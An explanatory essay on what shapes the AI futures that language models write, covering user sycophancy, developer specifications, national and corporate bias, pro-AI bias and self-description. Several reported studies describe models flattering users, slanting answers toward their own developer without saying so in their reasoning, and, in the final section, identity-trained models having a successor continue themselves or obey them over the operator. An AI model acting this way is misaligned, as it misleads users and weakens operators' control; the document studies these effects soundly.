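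Loaded words in a prompt may produce a scenario that matches the user's view without any preference tuning. People who write "doomer" often go on to mock the worry, so a model could do the same because such text usually continues that way. This would be the same process by which "The AI woke up" leads to science fiction, and it could happen in a base model.

Applying any of this to AI futures is an inference. A question about 2040 has no known answer, which might make a model's answers easier to sway. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives this idea some support. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two other subjects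 where people can't look up the answers.

A model asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, however, can fall back on a published figure. The models in Kauk's survey may have done this, although Kauk's prompt contained no opinion for them to agree with. My guess is that a user's stated attitude affects the scenarios a model writes more than the probabilities it gives, but nobody has measured either effect.

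### A test with three users

A direct test would send one request, such as "Write a scenario for AI in 2040", from three invented users. The first adds that AI frightens them, the second adds nothing, and the third adds that AI excites them. Each request goes into a new chat with memory off, many times over, and readers who don't know which user it came from classify the endings. The results might look like this:

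| User | Catastrophic endings | Odds of catastrophe | Difference from neutral | Odds compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 1.5 | +30 points | 3.5 times as high |
| Neutral | 30% | 0.43 | | |
| Optimistic | 10% | 0.11 | −20 points | 3.9 times as low |

The worried user moves the model more when the change is measured in percentage points, but the optimist moves it slightly more in odds. Percentage points are easier to understand, but odds allow a fairer comparison between models with different neutral rates. The researcher should report the rate for each user separately, because the three rates average 33%, close enough to the neutral 30% to hide the effect.

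To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of scenarios needed from each user is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Distinguishing 60% from 30% takes about 40 scenarios per user, and distinguishing 30% from 10% takes about 59. Making both comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this raises the larger figure to about 72. Small shifts take far more scenarios to detect. A rise from 30% to 35% would require nearly 1,400 per user.

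Even a large sample could mislead if every worried user wrote the same sentence, because the result might depend on one word in it. Twenty different sentences for each attitude would be safer. Developers could also train models to pass the test, a risk that *SWAY* raises about any published sycophancy benchmark, and using new wording makes this harder. Adding a fourth user who is frightened of something unrelated, such as surgery, would show whether a gloomy tone alone is enough to make the scenario more pessimistic.

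The shift could also go against the user's view. If a model responds to a frightened user with reassurance, it might write fewer catastrophes for that user than for a neutral one. The reassurance would be pleasant to hear but wouldn't agree with the user, so a test that measured only agreement would miss it.

### Tailoring and sycophancy

A model can reasonably write different futures for different users. Someone who asks for a pessimistic scenario should get one, and a worried user who leaves the ending open may well want a story that explores the worry. But when users ask for the model's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, they should all get the same number, whatever their own views.

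| Request | What can vary with the user | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a pessimistic scenario." | The ending, the mood and the plot | Any real facts it relies on |
| "Write a scenario", from a worried user | Which danger it explores | Any statement of how likely that danger is |
| "Give me the best case against worrying about AI." | Which arguments appear | The accuracy of each argument |
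| "What do you think the probability is?" | The tone and the amount of explanation | The probability |

The three-user test therefore needs a second part in which the model gives its estimate. If the scenarios change but the estimate doesn't, the model is probably tailoring its stories; if both change, it is being sycophantic. Recording only whether a model agrees would miss a move from 10% to 13%, so a continuous measure, such as the one proposed in *Pander Score* (2026), suits forecasts better. If a model's repeated estimates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, about 28 answers per user would usually be enough to detect a three-point difference.

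There is one good reason for an estimate to change, which is that the user has supplied evidence. Bayes' rule sets the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(remark | catastrophe is coming) / P(remark | it is not).

If a model gives a neutral user a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a worried user 25%, the odds have risen from 1:9 to 1:3. That change is justified only if the user's worry is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. This is hard to defend, because plenty of people would worry about AI in either world. An engineer's detailed description of an unpublished accident might justify a change that large, if the account is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research showing that models move further towards a user's beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

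The same review describes an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If this also happens with views on AI risk, a worried user and an optimistic one could consult the same model and end up further apart, both believing they had checked their opinion with an independent source.

A model can also flatter the user without changing what it says about the risk. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* calls this social sycophancy. For example, a model might keep its estimate at 10% but tell a worried user that they see the danger more clearly than most people. The estimate would pass the three-user test, but the user might still come away more convinced.

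### What the Model Spec asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a similar rule. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may sympathise with the user's view, but it should not change its own stance "solely to agree". In ChatGPT, personalisation can't override this rule.

Framing is more flexible than the model's estimate of the risk. In one example, a frustrated user says, "I don't want to hear about both sides!", and in the approved answer the model agrees to present things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. An optimist could therefore ask for only the optimistic arguments about AI and get them. The estimate should stay the same, but a user who hears only one side for an hour may stop asking for it.

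The 2025 rules also forbid white lies. When a user who cheated on a partner asks whether the partner will forgive them, the approved answer offers sympathy and declines to predict. By the same reasoning, a frightened user who asks whether humanity will be all right should get kindness without false reassurance. However, models should also, by default, express uncertainty in words and give percentages only when asked, which may make sycophancy harder to notice. If a model calls a catastrophe "a real possibility" to one user and "unlikely" to another, the two phrases could describe the same 10% estimate or two different estimates.

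OpenAI revised the document twice in the second half of 2026. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The question "Since AI will wipe us out by 2035, should I cash in my pension?" contains such a premise, and a sycophantic answer would give pension advice without questioning it.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the October version warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Such a model fails people when they need it most, in situations they did not anticipate. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. A model that follows both warnings would not exaggerate the danger to please a worried user or quietly write a hopeful scenario to cheer them up.

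OpenAI's updated Model Spec has a new section on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These are the influences that users are least likely to notice. A user's preferences can properly change the scenario a model writes, but they don't affect how likely a catastrophe is.

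KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not use context "merely because it is available" or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. So if a user asks for a grim story in March, the model should not assume they want grim forecasts in June. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context.

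KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer. Asking the same question in a new chat with memory off is a better check, because a model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong.

In a March 2026 test, before either revision, OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the spec. That score covers everything from safety to the quality of the work, so a model could score well and still be sycophantic about AI risk.

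Training against sycophancy can also go too far. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a small objection whether or not the claim deserves one, and suggests that avoiding sycophancy may be the reason. This is one user's impression. If it is right, models might give worried users lower estimates of AI risk than they give neutral users, and optimists higher ones, so the estimates would still depend on the user's view.

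## Differences between developers and between countries

A developer's opinion of AI can influence a chat model's answers, as can the user's. Every chat model comes from a company with its own view of where the technology is going, and usually a commercial interest in it. Some companies publish part of that view in their developer specifications.

### What developers write about progress

In September 2025, OpenAI added a sentence to its Model Spec saying that the assistant should draw inspiration from "humanity's history of innovation", because progress and technology "have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth" (OpenAI). The assistant should also try to help continue that momentum. The word "consistently" is important because one of the main disagreements about AI is whether it will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Bostrom's arguments about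 superintelligence are largely arguments that it won't.

The writer Vauhini Vara criticised the addition in *The Atlantic* in December 2025. According to Briefly's summary of the article, *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, Vara thinks the addition conflicts with the document's rule that the assistant should take an objective point of view, because technology has done harm as well as good and its rewards are unevenly spread. The article opens with an email from a relative, apparently written by a chatbot, that praised Vara's balanced view of AI's benefits in an interview where Vara had been critical.

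The email arrived in the summer, before OpenAI added the sentence, so the sentence can't have caused it. And a chatbot asked to write a kind note might praise almost anything. Neither point affects Vara's argument about the document, since a model's responses can't present the benefits of technology as an open question and also assume the answer.

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025) notes that Vara also cites *Objectivity*, a 2007 book by the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. It quotes a passage that describes a contraption soldered together from mismatched parts. If objectivity is like that, a rule to be objective about AI in 2040 leaves a lot undecided. A model could follow it by giving optimists and pessimists equal space, reporting only published estimates, or leaving out every judgement about whether an outcome is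 good.

The rest of the passage supports a milder reading. It says that the assistant's optimism doesn't require "a cheerful spin" and that it shouldn't sugar-coat things. In the only example, a user wants to draw faces better, and a reply is rejected for being too optimistic. Users can also override the whole passage. Elsewhere, the same document lists predictions among the subjects a model should express uncertainty about. But another passage says the assistant should be humble "while not downplaying its own capabilities and potential", which is closer to a view about AI itself.

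The sentence about innovation has probably not survived the October 2026 revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, and the sentence was in a group of passages about the assistant's style and personality. Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions lists two nearby phrases, "love humanity" and "be curious", among the removals, but doesn't mention this sentence. The rule about objectivity remains as one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America. If the sentence was removed, the document no longer contains the conflict Vara identified, though models trained on the earlier version may keep the habit.

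The new text also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The warning matters when a user asks what a good future with AI would look like. A model has to describe some future in its answer, but it could describe several that different people would want, or state whose values it has assumed.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec sets out rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude that it can be different from the AIs in stories and stereotypes. This guidance concerns Claude's view of itself, so it should affect how Claude describes its own future more than how it writes fiction.

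Under the constitution, Claude should take into account legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. For example, it should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company. By the same reasoning, it should be as willing to write a scenario in which Anthropic's model causes a disaster as one in which OpenAI's does. A researcher could test this by swapping the company names in otherwise identical requests.

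The document isn't neutral about AI, however. It describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, but also expresses the hope that models like Claude will compress decades of progress into years. Training on the document exposes a model to both of these views from its developer.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't have affected anything the company's models had written by then. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. If that version affects the models' stories at all, they might include more AI characters that let people switch them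 off.

### What their chief executives write

Chief executives have described the future much less cautiously than the specifications do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, OpenAI's Sam Altman promises that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy.

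Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies.
- The arrival of AGI appears as the next step in history, not as a decision.
- The writer admits real risks, but inside an optimistic story.
- The company seems essential to a good outcome, although the essay never presents it as a business.

The third move is much like the "challenges remain" of a chat model's hopeful ending. Barkett also points out that the essays don't mention, even as bad ideas, futures in which other institutions lead AI development or in which it goes at a different speed. The world's poor appear as people whom AI will help, but they have no part in deciding what it should do.

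Barkett chose and interpreted these two essays without a comparison group, so other technology executives may write the same way about batteries or rockets. The essays are also not direct evidence of what models write. They were widely read and are probably in many models' training data, but so are thousands of other texts about AI. They are more useful for suggesting what researchers could count in model-written scenarios, such as how often a government, a public laboratory or a poor country makes a decision that changes the outcome.

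### Three models describe 2050

The closest thing to a direct comparison between developers is a University of Turku master's thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025). Lantta collected 108 descriptions of that year, 36 each from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, using separate kinds of prompt for possible, probable and preferable futures.

The thesis was about religion, not AI. Lantta looked for traditional religion and for the "secular sacred", meaning outlooks that work somewhat like a religion without being one, and found six themes: digital humanism, secular humanism, transhumanism, holistic spirituality, ecospirituality, and traditional culture and religion. Transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits, is the theme most closely connected to AI because it often includes belief in a coming superintelligence.

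The word "religion" appeared only three times in all 108 descriptions. Lantta concludes that the models are biased towards secular Western societies and worldviews, most likely because of their training data. Most people belong to a religion, and demographers don't expect that to change by 2050, so the near absence of religion from these descriptions is a large omission. Barkett found a similar gap in the chief executives' essays, which leave out the views of many of the people affected.

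Lantta found that themes differed clearly between the futures the models described as probable and those they described as preferable. The themes differed less between the three models, even though one comes from a Chinese company.

However, 36 descriptions per model are too few to rule out moderate differences. With samples of that size, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference when a theme appears in 50% of one model's futures and 20% of another's. Detecting a difference between 50% and 35% with the same reliability would take about 167 descriptions per model. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

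Earlier research that Lantta reviews gives another reason for caution about a model's apparent politics. Several studies placed popular models on the left, but in another, ChatGPT's answers to a moral values questionnaire came out as conservative or liberal depending on the order of the prompts.

### The same sentence with a different name

A scenario about AI needs countries and companies as characters. A language model's general associations may influence which of them it portrays as stealing an AI model, breaking a treaty or running a careful laboratory.

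Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured such associations on a very large scale. They wrote sentences that contained enough information for a model to classify them, and changed only the name. In one sentence, X published an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible", whether X is Sweden or Algeria. If a model gives Sweden a better score than Algeria, the name must be responsible.

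For each name and sentence, the researchers calculated

δ = (s − μ) / σ,

where s is the model's score for that name, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for all names in the same sentence. They then averaged δ over about 1,000 sentences for each task. A positive result means that a model treats a name more favourably than the average name of its kind. The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories, with 16 models and about 1.9 billion data points.

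| | Most favourable scores | Least favourable scores |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Sweden +0.62, Denmark +0.60, Norway +0.58 | North Korea −1.26, Gaza Strip −1.01, Syria −0.91 |
| Companies | Google +0.82, Microsoft +0.69, Coca-Cola +0.64 | PDVSA (Venezuela's state oil company) −0.59, Zimbabwe Defence Industries −0.54, National Railways of Zimbabwe −0.38 |
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern +0.55, Alexei Navalny +0.50, Joe Biden +0.37 | Donald Trump −0.87, Silvio Berlusconi −0.63, Marine Le Pen −0.52 |

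On average, models favoured Western countries over those of the global South, Western companies over others, and politicians of the left and centre over those of the right. The two companies with the best scores both develop AI, but neither made any of the models in the audit, which came from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families. A model can therefore favour an AI developer that played no part in tuning it, so a flattering portrayal of a company is weak evidence that the company arranged it.

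A single score for a country can hide large differences between tasks. Israel's score was positive on three of the four tasks for countries, averaging 0.149, but was −0.427 on detecting breaches of international law. A model might therefore portray the same country as a capable partner in one scenario and as a lawbreaker in another.

Elbouanani and colleagues also compared languages. The bias was in the same direction in all three, but its average size was more than twice as large in English (0.203) as in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088). Russian entities scored slightly worse when the models were asked in Russian than in English. The researchers report the same pattern for Chinese entities when the models were asked in Chinese, although the two figures they give seem to show the opposite if read in the same order.

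The overall patterns held across model families. The Chinese Qwen models shared the Western-leaning preferences of the American and French ones. The model tested from Aya, a Canadian family, had learned from data translated from English. It was about as biased as models are in English, and its biases varied less between languages than those of other multilingual models. This suggests that the origin of the training text matters more than the company's nationality.

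Larger models were more biased than smaller ones (0.105 compared with 0.076). Instruction training reduced the bias without changing its direction, but the effect size was very small. Newer Qwen models were slightly more biased than older ones of the same size.

The audit didn't include GPT, Gemini or Claude, and Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying its results directly to open-ended writing, because every task was a classification. Some of the scores may also reflect knowledge of the world, since a careful reader would also hesitate to call North Korea's promises credible. If the associations carry over to AI futures, which can be tested, models will tend to put the responsible laboratory in California or Stockholm and the reckless one in Moscow or Pyongyang, even when the user asks in Russian.

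### Chinese and Western models

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), cited by Elbouanani and colleagues, suggests larger differences between developers. It asked models to describe prominent and controversial people from recent history, then assessed how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models disagreed about important figures in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model gave different assessments in English and Chinese.

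The two results can both be right. When a model classifies a sentence, the sentence supplies the evidence and the model only picks a label. In a description, the model also chooses which facts to mention, so differences in training or tuning can affect the text in more ways. A scenario leaves even more open, which is a reason to expect the study of descriptions to be the better guide to the AI futures that models write.

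No published study appears to have compared Chinese and Western models on the future of AI or on how governments should regulate it. Sorting the published answers from Kauk's survey by the developer's home country may give a partial answer. The models' estimates of catastrophe were close together, but countries could still differ by several points.

### Possible causes of national differences

If such a difference exists, one possible cause is that public debate about AI varies between countries. Barkett cites research in which the public, particularly in the global South, cared more about precaution, fair distribution and local control than the people who build AI did. A model trained mainly on text from one country might reproduce the hopes and fears expressed in that text. But most large models, including those made outside English-speaking countries, train on a lot of English, which would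 weaken any such effect.

The same model can write different futures depending on the language of the prompt. A Chinese request makes Chinese documents more relevant to the prediction, just as "The AI woke up" makes science fiction more relevant. Translation can also make the future more dramatic, because the Chinese word chosen for "scenario" might suggest a film script more strongly than a planning document.

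Laws restrict what a company may let its model write. China's interim rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They don't forbid stories about human extinction, but they might discourage Chinese companies from letting their models write stories in which the Communist Party loses control of an AI system or uses it against the public. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, which gives companies a reason to tune their models toward whatever officials accept as neutral.

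Training on another company's output works in the opposite direction, because it makes models more alike. It crosses borders easily. OLMo 3, an American model, learned partly from text by QwQ, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose that model A writes catastrophes in a share a of its AI stories, and that model B would do so in a share b if it learned only from its own sources. If a fraction w of B's relevant training comes from A and B simply averages the two, the difference between them shrinks to

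(1 − w)(b − a).

With a = 20%, b = 50% and w = 0.6, B writes catastrophes in 32% of its stories, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 12. Two models that write similar futures may therefore come from countries with very different debates about AI.

Shared oddities are better evidence of such borrowing than shared plots. Two models could both write about a race between laboratories because both were trained on news articles. If both also named the chief scientist Elias and put a lighthouse in the story, they would be more likely to share a source of model-written text. Even then, one model need not have learned from the other, because both could have learned these details from a third model's stories on the web.

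### Separating the causes

Suppose someone repeatedly asks ChatGPT in English and DeepSeek in Chinese for an AI scenario, and finds catastrophes in 30% of ChatGPT's answers and 14% of DeepSeek's. The gap could come from the language of the request or from differences in the two products' training text, tuning, filters, hidden instructions or sampling settings, so it would not show that Chinese models are more optimistic.

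Asking both models in both languages would already help. The numbers below are invented.

| | English request | Chinese request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 14% |

Here, switching from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 12 points for each model, while switching models lowers it by only 4, so language accounts for three-quarters of the original 16-point gap. If DeepSeek's rate had fallen in Chinese and ChatGPT's had not, the cause would more likely be something specific to how DeepSeek handles Chinese, such as a filter.

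This design still treats each company as a single package. To find out which part matters, researchers have to change one part at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Language of the request | One model, with the same request in several languages and several translations into each |
| The developer's tuning | A base model and its tuned versions, given the same openings |
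| A filter on the company's service | The same released model on the company's own service and on a private computer, with identical settings |
| A sentence in a specification | Two copies of a model, trained on versions of the document with and without the sentence |
| Another company's output | Two copies of a base model, one trained on that output and one on answers written by people |
| National debate about AI | Two models trained in the same way on the same text, except for the documents about AI |

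Outsiders can make the first comparison with any chat model. The second and third require a developer that releases its models, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI could properly test the effect of its sentence about innovation. Comparing answers from before and after September 2025 wouldn't isolate that effect, because OpenAI changed many other things over the same period. An outsider could put the sentence in an open model's system prompt, but this would show only whether including it in the prompt changes a scenario, not whether training on it does.

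The last comparison is the most expensive because it has to begin with pretraining. Tice and colleagues have shown that this is possible at a small scale. Researchers could repeat their experiment with Chinese and American writing about AI, translated into one language so that the training data differs only in content. They could then have the models write scenarios as well as answer multiple-choice questions.

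## Whether a model can be neutral about its own successors

Anyone who asks ChatGPT about AI in 2040 is asking a product about the products that will replace it. If a human expert were in a similar position, readers would want to know about any conflict of interest. For a language model, "conflict of interest" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
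|---|---|---|
| The developer profits from a favourable picture of AI, and this affects the text. | The model treats its own developer better than it treats rivals. | It treats all developers alike. |
| Training gave the model a flattering idea of itself. | The model predicts better behaviour from "you" than from AI systems in general. | Its predictions are the same for both. |
| The model has interests of its own. | It favours its own continuation in many different situations, even against instructions. | It does so only when a prompt or training text supplies the motive. |

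Companies that sell AI profit when people think well of it, but that alone doesn't show that the profit motive affects what their models write. A model could also describe itself favorably without its developer intending it, perhaps because it was trained on advertisements for helpful assistants. Neither kind of slant requires the model to have motives of its own.

### Advice, salaries and degrees

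*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that models favour AI. It reports three experiments on the same 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In the first experiment, each model gave five ranked recommendations in response to each of 100 requests for advice on investments, courses, careers and start-ups. No request mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, at an average position of 1.2. It was in nearly every list about courses and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. All the requests were for the best or most promising current options, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such wording made models recommend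 AI more often.

The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with US government records of each job's prevailing wage, which is the standard rate for that kind of work in that area. The researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs that had the same occupation code, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others.

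Changing only the job title in 495 of the matched pairs, from the ordinary title to the AI one, raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more, so the models' ratio of AI to ordinary pay was about 7% higher than the recorded ratio (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

This benchmark may make the models look more biased than they are. Jobs with the same occupation, state and wage level tend to have similar prevailing wages whatever their titles, but employers may pay AI staff well above the prevailing wage, so some of the extra 7% could be correct. The experiment still shows that the job title alone changes a model's estimate.

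In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme awarded in a year. The researchers used 608 annual records to compare AI programmes with matched programmes in neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models overestimated the AI programmes by 28% more than the others. The gap was 39% against computer science alone, and 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year.

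In 209 of the 608 records, the true number of degrees was zero, so the researchers added one to every count before calculating ratios. A guess of one degree when the true number is zero therefore counts as a doubling, and the 28% could correspond to a small number of actual degrees.

All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments. A commercial motive could explain this, but so could the many enthusiastic articles about AI that were probably in all the models' training data. Testing a model from a non-profit developer, such as OLMo 3, would help separate the two explanations. The experiments concern present-day careers and courses, so they offer only indirect evidence about how models portray the future of AI.

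### Models and their own developers

A commercial motive should make a model respond more favourably to news about its own company than to news about rivals. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty*, using a method they registered in advance. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comment using 25 prompts. Other models then scored how favourable each response was.

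The partiality score measures how much more favourably a company's models discuss its own bad news than other companies' bad news, after allowing for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges. A score of 1 would mean that the models were entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. The score was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. For Alibaba, Meta and Google, it was too close to zero to count as an effect.

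Google and Meta also have good reason to want favourable coverage, so a commercial interest doesn't always make a model partial. At each of the four companies with partial models, the newest model tested was the least partial. Newer models may actually be less partial, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of AI futures by asking models for forecasts. In one prompt, a user considering an investment in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models' estimates did not change when it was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when it was Google.

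The models may have taken this as a question about the named company's prospects. A further prompt made that reading much harder to defend by asking for the probability that any company will reach AGI with language models. In it, the user shared a tweet that argued language models will not lead to AGI and tagged a company at the end. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the tagged company was Anthropic, and their reasoning mostly didn't mention this influence.

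A model can also favour its developer by choosing which facts to report. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user with a job offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can make a dull job more interesting, but only 15% did when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A model writing a scenario could select evidence in the same way, even if every fact it included was true.

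These biases were often small. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than other models. The tests also don't show why a model is partial. Finke and Casper give three possible reasons: the company intended the bias, the bias was a side effect of something like training on employees' writing, or the model developed its own goal of protecting the company.

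Changing the developer's name in the system prompt would be an easy first check. If a Claude model started to favour Google after being told that Google had made it, the partiality would come from the role in the prompt. If it still favoured Anthropic, the cause would more likely be something it had learned about Anthropic.

### Whether models favour their own writing

A planner might ask a model to choose the best of several scenarios, some written by people and some by models. Laurito and colleagues tested a similar choice in 2025, using descriptions of products, research papers and films. For products, models chose the model-written description over the human-written one 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did.

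*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that models shared a strong preference for model-written text but showed no clear extra preference for their own. After controlling for how appealing all the judges found each model's writing and how readily each judge chose model-written text, the remaining preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

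Other studies have found such loyalty, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of it was measurement error. A model that gets a question wrong is often also poor at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. They therefore compared how often a model chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong answer. Uncertainty about the answers accounted for, on average, about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. Some self-preference remained, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was stronger when a model recognised the text as its own.

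Experiments with model-name labels have produced mixed results. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers, all written by the same model but randomly labelled with different models' names. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26% (chance would give 25% each). But when four models scored cybersecurity plans in *Structured but Fragile* (2026), on average they scored a plan no higher when it was labelled with their own name.

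Models' shared preference for model-written text is probably the larger problem for AI futures. Even if a model doesn't favor itself or its developer, a planner who lets it choose between scenarios may end up with mostly model-written ones, including their tidy endings.

### How models describe themselves

Early studies of models' self-descriptions are now mainly of historical interest. For *Uncovering ChatGPT's narrative identity through a psycholinguistic perspective*, Gnerre and Biassoni (2025) collected 240 texts from GPT-3.5 in May 2023. A quarter described the model as it was, a quarter imagined it 50 years in the future, and the rest described the world at the same two times. A program then counted words in categories such as emotion and certainty.

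The researchers concluded that ChatGPT, unlike people, became more confident when it described its own future. They based this on words such as "always" and "never", which rose from 0.04% of the text to 0.28%. The descriptions of the future averaged only 59 words, so even the higher rate is about one such word in every six descriptions. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 3.8% of the same texts, about 14 times as much. In the published example, ChatGPT wrote several times that its future is difficult to predict, but also that it expects to be "much more advanced and sophisticated". The descriptions of the future were more positive in tone than those of the present, for both the model and the world.

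For *Your friendly AI assistant*, van Es and Nguyen (2024) spent a month asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to draw themselves. The 50 images and 58 accompanying texts presented ChatGPT as futuristic, human-like, intelligent and above all friendly. Within about a year, users were posting the bleak comics in which ChatGPT appeared as a captive robot. The requests and the image generator were different, so the change doesn't show that the model had come to see itself differently.

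A newer study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), tests whether such descriptions are accurate. The researchers had 12 model versions predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour on nine sets of tests. A model that knows itself should be able to tell which situations make it misbehave more.

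| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions were perfect, and 0 would mean they were useless. The models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about assistants, and have little special knowledge of themselves.

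Asking about "you" made the answers more flattering. When the models had only a description of the situation, they estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on tests of ability. This is the best available evidence that models are biased in their own favour, although the researchers added the comparison after seeing the main results. If the pattern extends to AI futures, a question such as "Will you and your successors be safe?" would get a more optimistic answer than the same question about AI systems in general.

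### Handing over to a successor

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, directly tested how models treat a successor. They trained separate copies of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the copy, "I" referred to the model's weights (its trained parameters), the running process, the whole model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

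Each copy then had to imagine that it had built a more capable successor and would soon retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it put the copy's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator.

| What "I" refers to | Own continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| The weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
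| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| The model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| The goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| The preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Without the added training, the models almost always left decisions about the successor to the operator, which is evidence against a built-in wish to continue through a successor. But training on statements about identity was enough by itself to produce something like that wish. The effect appeared mainly when the successor could count as the same "I", for example because it belonged to the same family or had the same goal.

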